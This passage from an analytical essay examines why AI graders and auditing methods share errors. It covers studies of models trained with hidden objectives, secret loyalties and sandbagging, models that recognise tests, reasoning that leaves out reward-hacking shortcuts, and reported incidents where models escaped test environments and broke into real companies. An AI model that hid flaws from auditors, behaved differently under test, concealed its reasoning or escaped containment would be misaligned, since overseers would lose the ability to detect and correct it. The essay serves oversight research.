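Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But the trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum possible of 429. Nearly every trio was therefore either perfect or wrong on almost all the hard cases. These numbers would fit about 18 programs sharing the same faults, in which case the others would have outvoted them in a vote among all 48.

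In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs added 44% of the reliability it would have added if failures were independent, and voting among programs from a single model added less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. When the researchers inspected the code by hand, they found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

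### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by the company Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had nine wrong options, while the Stanford questions had three.

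On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same basic architecture 7.6 points more often. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree more often, by 5 points on that leaderboard and 13.5 points on the Stanford one, even if different companies made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

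These percentages don't directly give the rate of false passes. A question with ten options has nine wrong answers, but the only wrong verdict on a dangerous AI is a pass, so two graders that are both wrong about it must agree. The factions need to know how often both graders are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy. From the probabilities that two models assign to each option, they calculate how often the models would choose the same one. They compare this with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

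similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models, even between models from different developers. Their preliminary look at the causes found that harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to restore variety.

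Better models can share fewer mistakes even if they agree more often when both are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 30% of questions and choose the same wrong option in half of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 15% of all questions. If their successors are both wrong on only 5% of questions but choose the same wrong option in 80% of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 4% of all questions.

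Similarity also affects grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for real differences in accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones. A faction that grades an AI with a related model will probably get marks that are too generous, and using a grader from another company would only partly fix this.

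### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli scored each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, then calculated the correlation between the two judges' scores for all 36 pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of judgments then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

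All nine judges were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The same data show that shared errors can reduce the risk from the unilateralist's curse, where a single mistake is enough to do the damage, but also make a majority vote less reliable. The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. At least one was wrong on 71% of the sentence pairs, compared with about 97% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicts about 94%.

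Kohli's simulation accounted for differences in difficulty between sentence pairs, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. These differences explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groupings. But the pairs that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of coincident failure could still apply. The judges shared at least one bias, toward reporting contradictions where there were none. This accounted for about half of the errors on the pairs that all nine got wrong.

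Judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than judges from different developers, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Several obvious remedies also failed, judging by the effective numbers.

| Panel | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|
| All nine judges | 2.18 |
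| Nine judges, question reworded | 2.17 |
| Nine judges, more randomness in their answers | 2.17 |
| Five judges, averaged over all possible choices | 1.96 |
| Nine judges, reasoning step by step | 1.94 |
| The best judge from each of the seven developers | 1.93 |

Weighting the votes didn't help much either. Across four sets of questions, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Sentence pairs with no clear answer may explain part of the problem, but the effective number of independent judges rose only to 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators did better than the models, and was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators, but leaves open whether a mixed panel of people and models would beat the models alone.

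Kohli and others compare a panel with its best member, which is a demanding standard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

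Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. That seems too strong, because the 15 models averaged 0.746 and only four beat the vote. Kohli's panel also did 4.5 points better than its average judge. Without an answer key, factions can't be sure which grader is best, and voting is safer than picking one at random.

The Colombian questions also show that models can share errors for reasons unrelated to how developers build them. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models hadn't received, or to a court ruling too recent for their training data. Adding more graders can't supply the missing evidence, and the same is true when factions all rely on one incomplete safety report. Besides better models, Manrique and colleagues favour giving the models authoritative sources.

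### Questions that defeat every model

The correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often all of them fail, as the earlier example of five yes-or-no verdicts showed. Chen (2026) stresses in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this is true of any group of three or more. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. Now suppose that either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and that the four possible combinations are equally common. Any two models still look independent, but all three are wrong one time in four. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally common combinations, any two still look independent but all three are never wrong together.

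Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. To test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted this, Chen assumed that each right or wrong answer depends on an underlying tendency that follows a bell curve, much like the factions' estimates in the earlier models. The average correlation between these tendencies implied that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems, and using a separate correlation for every pair raised this only to 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the same pattern appeared in programming tasks. Chen attributes the gap to a few problems that every model gets wrong. No vote among the models can get those right, so factions would do better to measure how often all their methods fail together than to infer it from pairs.

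The form of the question mattered as much as its subject. When Chen set 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that none of them got right. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck. A pass-or-fail verdict is even easier to get right by luck, so if one grader among many fails a dangerous AI, it may not have found any evidence that would persuade the others.

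Mixing models helped when they were about equally accurate. On one set of questions, votes among three such models beat votes among three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model. On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and could have been chance. When Chen tested every possible trio from a group of 15 models, regardless of accuracy, the vote scored an average of 10 points lower than the trio's best model on the harder questions, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

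### When two models accept the same false claim

The quantity closest to a shared false pass appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

P(both accept) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

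The first term is the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, if each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.25, the terms are 1% and 2.25%, so 3.25% of false claims are accepted by both models.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, comparing the models' own yes-or-no answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairs of probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of ordinary answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The rate expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the amount added by correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. These probes read the models doing the judging, so the result doesn't measure how well an interpretability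 method would work on a suspect AI.

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a faction choosing a second grader would learn much more by measuring its errors than by checking who made it.

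Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it misses every case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Likewise, the test would catch two graders that both approved an AI's plan and its exact opposite, but not two that had been consistently fooled.

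On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier trained to detect the remaining shared errors scored 0.82 on familiar data but only about 0.65 on new datasets. It did just as well when it read one model's activations instead of both, which again suggests that making a grader more accurate would help more than finding a better way to compare two graders.

### From known answers to trustworthiness

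Error correlations are easy to calculate when researchers have an answer key, as they did in all these experiments. No such key exists for an AI whose aims are in doubt, and a correlation measured on mathematics problems or points of Colombian law does not automatically apply to verdicts on whether an AI is trustworthy.

The correlation could well be higher for those verdicts. Unlike radar readings processed by software, a misaligned AI might try to fool every grader at once. Training could have a similar effect, because if a developer trains an AI until one grader approves of it, the AI may learn to satisfy other graders with the same blind spots.

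Factions' errors might also be less correlated than these experiments suggest, because factions could gather different kinds of evidence. One might watch the AI at work for months while another examined its internal computations. The judges in these experiments mostly worked from identical text, and none of the experiments varied the evidence that much.

For rival factions too, the fact that two graders were built separately is poor evidence that their errors are independent. If each grader wrongly passes 10% of dangerous AIs and their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous AIs will pass both. Correlations of 0.25 and 0.39, like those that Gorbett and colleagues and Kohli measured, would raise this to 3.3% and 4.5%. If both graders wrongly passed the same AIs, the rate would be 10%, the highest possible. A cautious group of factions would plan for 10% and rely on a lower figure only after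 testing both graders on the same set of AIs known to be dangerous.

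## Tests of auditing methods on AIs with known hidden flaws

Researchers need AIs with known flaws to measure how often two auditing methods pass the same dangerous AI. They train a flaw into an ordinary model, then ask auditors to look for it without telling them what it is. Researchers call these AIs model organisms, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

These studies cover three ways of auditing an AI: behavioural tests, interpretability methods and examination of the training data. The main studies give success rates for each method but don't report how often two methods missed the same flaw, so readers have to infer the overlap from results for particular flaws.

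### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, even where they rewarded the wrong things, and to hide this. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three could study its weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

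*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which three of four teams found an AI's hidden objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the AI. Because that team had neither the weights nor the training data, the contest can't show which of the two it needed. The three successes also don't amount to three independent methods, since those teams all worked from the same material.

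Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, give a starker summary of the same study. They report that sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, could recover the hidden objective, while asking the model about it, the most obvious behavioural test, never worked under realistic conditions. This comparison covers only one flaw.

### Thirteen sets of tools and 56 models

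Human teams can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use AI systems as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. One flaw was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The team planted each flaw using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used two kinds of further training to teach the models not to confess.

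The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the suspect model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the flaw, and another AI judged whether any was right. Each set-up had 16 runs on each suspect model.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Flaw found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
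| Model writes the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Auditor starts the model's replies, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Model's internal state pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. Interpretability methods raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made the auditor slightly worse on models given the stronger training.

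The results for single flaws say more about overlap. One flaw was deferring to users who are wrong. Ordinary conversation found it in 17 of 64 runs, and the auditor with Petri's summaries found it in 41. Another was withholding information to protect animals, which ordinary conversation found in 60 of 64 runs and the auditor with Petri's summaries in only 37. Averaged over the two flaws, each set-up missed about 40% of the time. If the misses were unrelated, one run of each would both fail 15.6% of the time. Treating runs as independent once the flaw is fixed, the actual figures give

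(47/64 × 23/64 + 4/64 × 27/64) / 2 = 14.5%

Two runs of ordinary conversation would both fail 27% of the time, because the same flaw tends to make both fail. This is a small real example of the negative covariance that Littlewood and colleagues suspected might be only a mathematical curiosity. The evidence is weak, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two flaws for the difference between the tools' results, and two runs with Petri's summaries would both fail 15.4% of the time, hardly more often than the mixed pair.

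Interpretability also caught some flaws that conversation missed. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, ordinary conversation revealed the flaw in one run of 16, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in words, raised it to 14. But two of the behavioural tools with a helper AI each revealed the flaw in 15 runs without interpretability.

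By contrast, no interpretability method helped to find the flattery of Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that. A faction could have tested either model for months without noticing the flattery if its staff never claimed to work at Anthropic.

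On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, the methods failed together. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. If two methods each succeed 22.2% of the time, at least one of them succeeds in at most 44.4% of cases, so both must miss at least 55.6% of the time, however different they are. If their misses were independent, both would miss 60.5% of the time, so even perfectly complementary methods would do little better than independent ones. For models like these, factions need better methods before variety can help much.

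Sheshadri and colleagues publish success rates for every tool on every model, so other researchers could calculate the overlap properly with little effort, and the result would be useful.

The study also found a drawback of sharing that the mathematical models leave out. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect model only about a third as often as auditors without them. Half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to test ideas from those summaries, such as a wish for self-preservation, which the other auditors almost never raised. A common report can therefore add a shared error and also reduce the private checking that might have corrected it. If people behave the same way, factions should do their own testing before they read anyone else's results.

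### Examining the training data

Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower flaw, a secret loyalty to one politician. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to encourage extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did so about 70% of the time in new conversations with such users, but almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

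The researchers tried five behavioural techniques on seven models, with auditors given five levels of prior knowledge. Auditors at the lowest level knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Those at the second level knew that some models have secret loyalties, and those at the third also knew what triggered this loyalty. Across these three levels, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the flaw. Petri, which Sheshadri and colleagues also used, couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from unmodified ones either.

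Five techniques that seem different all missed the same models every time, so counting them as five independent judgments would have been a serious mistake. They probably failed together because each relied on a person or an AI thinking of the right thing to ask about.

Detection improved when the auditor knew the politician's name, but it stayed low, reaching 17% for direct questioning of one model. Rivalry could help here because each faction is likely to suspect an AI of loyalty to its own enemies, so five hostile factions would test for loyalty to different people. This could make the tests more varied than using five pieces of software would, provided the factions don't all start from the same list of questions.

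Examining the training data did find the flaw. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each was. The ratings identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though there were more false alarms as that share fell. This is the clearest case in these studies of one kind of evidence succeeding where another failed completely.

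However, the comparison overstates how well inspecting the data works. The planted conversations urged people towards political violence, which a reader would notice at once, but a subtler loyalty might look harmless. The method also works only if the sample contains a planted example. If planted examples make up 3.125% of the data, a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of containing none. At 0.3%, that chance rises to 74%. If every faction received the same sample and it contained none, they would all miss the flaw.

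Access is a greater obstacle for rivals. A developer can search its own training data, but other factions see only what the developer chooses to show them, so any examination they make of the data relies partly on the developer's word.

### False alarms that coincide

Most of these contests contain only flawed models, so they can't show whether different methods raise false alarms about the same trustworthy AIs. UK AISI and its partners deliberately included harmless models in a contest about sandbagging, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities by performing worse than they could on some tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

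The second team spent 160 person-hours examining five models, using methods that included reading transcripts, prompting, and classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones of sandbagging. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

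The distracting habits made honest models look suspicious in the transcripts and also set off the classifiers, so behavioural and interpretability methods shared a cause of false alarms. Their misses overlapped less, since the classifiers correctly flagged deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged them much more effective than the behavioural methods. But the team had trouble trusting those flags because the classifiers also raised false alarms.

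Retraining was the most effective way to detect sandbagging. A single correct worked example was enough to restore full performance in all the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models as well, so it too caused false alarms. Taylor and colleagues stress that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates, so the contest shows only that these overlaps can happen.

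### Why looking inside is not automatically a second opinion

Interpretability methods and behavioural tests often share several steps, so they may produce the same errors even though they rely on different evidence.

One shared step is the choice of inputs. A model's internal state depends on its input, so an interpretability method can examine only the states that the chosen prompts produce. In *AuditBench*, the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles used 50 general-purpose prompts. If none of them touched on the hidden flaw, the relevant part of the model may have stayed inactive, as it would in a conversation about something else. This may be why these tools couldn't find a model's flattery toward Anthropic's researchers, which depended on who the user was.

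Different tools are also often built from the same examples. Classifiers of internal states learn from cases that people have labelled honest or dishonest. If those labels are based on the models' observed behaviour, any behaviour that people have never recognised as dishonest will be missing from both internal and behavioural tests. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on a common set of 12 flawed models, covering six of the 14 flaws, which is sensible engineering but tunes every tool to the same known cases.

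Many auditors also take their tools from the same supplier. Training a good sparse autoencoder for a large model is expensive, and Sheshadri and colleagues used one that the company Goodfire had released publicly. Two rival factions could both download it, label its entries with the same language model, and each believe it had inspected the AI independently. For a closed model, they would also need the developer to give them access.

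In *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 interpreted every tool's output and made the guesses about hidden flaws, so more variety among the tools can't correct its errors of interpretation. In models that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles. Petri's summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, and the auditor mistook it for flattery.

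A feature of the suspect model can also help or hinder both methods at once. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of a small Llama model that they had trained to be biased about patients' sex, age or race when answering medical questions. The auditor could question the models, read their reasoning and use three interpretability tools. All three tools helped it find the racial bias. On the age bias, pushing the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

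Wang and colleagues then found that, among the models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.34) and showed more words related to it in a readout of their internal state (0.49). So when a model's bias was harder to see in its reasoning, it probably tended to be harder to see in the readout too. This resembles the varying difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The pattern isn't general, though. Among models biased about sex, those that had kept better conversational skills showed less of the bias internally.

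How much knowledge and skill a model kept depended partly on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Published success rates are therefore hard to apply to real AIs, whose flaws nobody planted, and factions that calibrate their tools on the same public collection of flawed models may all become overconfident for the same reason. Even a careful collection can contain faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had made many of their models write imaginary replies from the user, and they had to retrain the models and repeat the experiments.

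### When the AI recognises the test

The models in these studies had fixed flaws, but an AI that can tell when people are testing it may behave differently when it does, much as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests. The factions' common error then comes from the AI as well as from the tools, and it can appear even if the factions have never shared anything.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model and asked up to five questions about which kind each transcript was. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

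All 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. The four models with public weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Developers have since released stronger models, which on this trend are probably better at recognizing tests. On a subset of the tests, the newest models from the three companies answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average, so models from different developers can evidently recognize the signs of a test.

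These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. Counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training.

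A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness has little effect on behaviour when models mention it openly. But Li and colleagues list several experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour on safety questions. These results are compatible if models often don't mention the awareness that affects their behaviour.

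A commenter on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* highlights its observation that Google's models sometimes acted more safely when they thought they were being tested, and sometimes less safely, apparently because they thought they were being tested on their skill at deception. A test that models can recognise could therefore give every faction using it the same false alarm as easily as the same false pass.

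An AI might recognise a test because it has learned that particular test, or because tests in general have a certain look. The difference matters a great deal for rival factions. A popular test appears in papers, in public code and perhaps in the text from which later models learn, so each new user makes it a little more familiar. Suppose a dangerous AI passes an unfamiliar test 10% of the time and a recognised one 80% of the time. If it recognises the shared test with probability r, the false-pass rate is

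0.10 + 0.70 × r

The risk with a single shared test starts at 10%, but rises to 41% once the AI recognises the test about 44% of the time. This is the same risk as with five separate, unfamiliar tests. The advantage of sharing a test can therefore gradually disappear with use, even if the test stays the same.

If the AI recognises tests in general, private tests give little protection. Suppose r, the chance that the AI recognises a test, is 30%, which gives any one test a false-pass rate of 31%. If the AI's recognition of each of five tests is independent, a majority vote passes it 18% of the time. If it recognises either all five or none, the majority passes it 29% of the time, so the four extra tests barely help. Li and colleagues measured recognition across many tests at once, and their results suggest that a good part of it is general. They don't show that repeated use of one test makes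 models better at recognising it. Newer models do recognise tests better, which fits that explanation, but a simpler one is that newer models are better at most things.

To slow this process, factions could retire tests regularly and keep some unpublished. They could also rely more on records of the AI's real work, which contains no test for the AI to recognise. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Their software works with any test written for Inspect, the free UK AISI system that several governments already use, so a faction could do this with little effort or expense.

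### A training error that affects every reader of the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this reasoning is one of the easiest ways to see what an AI is doing, and factions with different graders and tests may all depend on it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an error in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts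 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A faction that tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

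Adding graders can't make up for reasoning that leaves the shortcut out. Suppose five factions each read the model's reasoning with a different grader, and each grader independently overlooks 10% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions. By the end of Google's run, the reasoning left out 36.4% of shortcuts, so all five graders would miss at least those. Each grader would miss 43% of all shortcuts, and someone who assumed that the five were independent would expect all of them to miss a given shortcut only 1.4% of the time. The developer's training caused the shared error before any faction began its evaluation.

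The remaining 63.6% of shortcuts were still visible, so a model that took many of them would probably be caught eventually. That is less reassuring if the model never discloses one particular kind of shortcut, or if a single act is enough to do the damage. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. For the other factions, this policy is a developer assurance, since only the developer can see what its training rewarded. They could reasonably ask for this commitment in writing, and check the AI's finished work as well as its account of that work.

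In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported some reassuring evidence that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. This finding and Google's figures can both be right, because OpenAI tested what models can do when told to, while Google's figures concern what training did to a model that nobody had asked to hide anything. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because OpenAI's test for it didn't yet exist.

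## Evaluation tools that rivals share today, and the testing failures of 2026

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, tests new AI models for several competing companies. In 2026 a fault in its test environments let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reach the internet, where they broke into real organisations' systems. This is the closest known case to a shared evaluation tool failing rival factions all at once, although the tool failed to contain the models rather than wrongly declaring them trustworthy.

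The tests measured hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides secret information (the flag) on a machine in an artificial network, and the model has to break in and fetch it. Companies switch off some of the safeguards on their public models for these exercises to learn what a model could do without them, which is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the artificial network.

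### Four companies and one open connection

An unrelated accident, in which Irregular had no part, led to the discovery. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its test environments. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages, used it to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

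Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 23 its staff began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. All three had happened in Irregular's environments. The instructions in each test stated that the model had no internet access, and both companies had believed this.

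In the most damaging incident, Irregular invented a target company without noticing that a real one used the same name for its website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented company, found the real one, and broke into its database in four runs. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

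Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet, and that one had exploited a real website whose name matched an invented target (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed a case of its own in the first week of August. In a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News, an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, a then-unreleased version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had altered a website's database in early July.

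Google was the last to comment, confirming on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular had run that test too and attributed the break-ins to the same security issues. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

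By then, Anthropic had also learned that the fault was older than it first thought. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review, its staff noticed that their search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's environments had therefore been open to the internet, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed.

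### Why five organisations missed it

Irregular and its four clients all had some chance to spot the fault, but break-ins were very rare. They occurred in six of the runs Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports them in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary alarms were of little use because a model taking a hacking test sets them off constantly.

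Spot checks would probably have failed as well. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six. They would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance. If all four clients had each read 1,000 runs, and break-ins were equally common at each, the chance that at least one client would have found one was 16%.

Trying to load a web page from inside the test machine would have been a far more effective check. The connection was presumably open in many runs where no model attacked anybody, so an engineer could have found it this way in a minute. Nobody tried this, apparently because each side understood the arrangement differently. A source told Axios that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each expected the tests to run. Irregular's chief executive,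 Dan Lahav, also cited time pressure in November, according to EconoTimes. Companies usually want these results within 48 to 72 hours.

Anthropic found the break-ins in records it already held, after a rival's accident with a different cause led it to check them for something it had not looked for before. When one faction discloses a failure, the others can learn where to look for problems of their own, even if they share no tools with it. The mathematical models leave out this argument for disclosure between rivals.

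Sharing an evaluator also helped once somebody had found the fault, because Irregular could warn its other clients within days and repair the environments for all of them. If each of the four companies had instead used its own evaluator, each with a 10% chance of leaving a connection open, the chance of at least one leak would have been 34%, compared with 10% for a single shared evaluator. Somebody would also have had to find each fault separately.

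That comparison would look much worse for sharing if the models had been trying to escape permanently. Four models loose at once could do things that one could not, especially if everyone who might stop them was busy dealing with their own model's escape.

### One incident or several

On August 14 Irregular published a postmortem arguing that its clients' disclosures concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single test scenario, the one with the unlucky company name. But Anthropic had described three different scenarios, and neither the PyPI package nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on that name. The open connection must have been the wider fault, and the name a narrower one that affected several companies' models in the same way.

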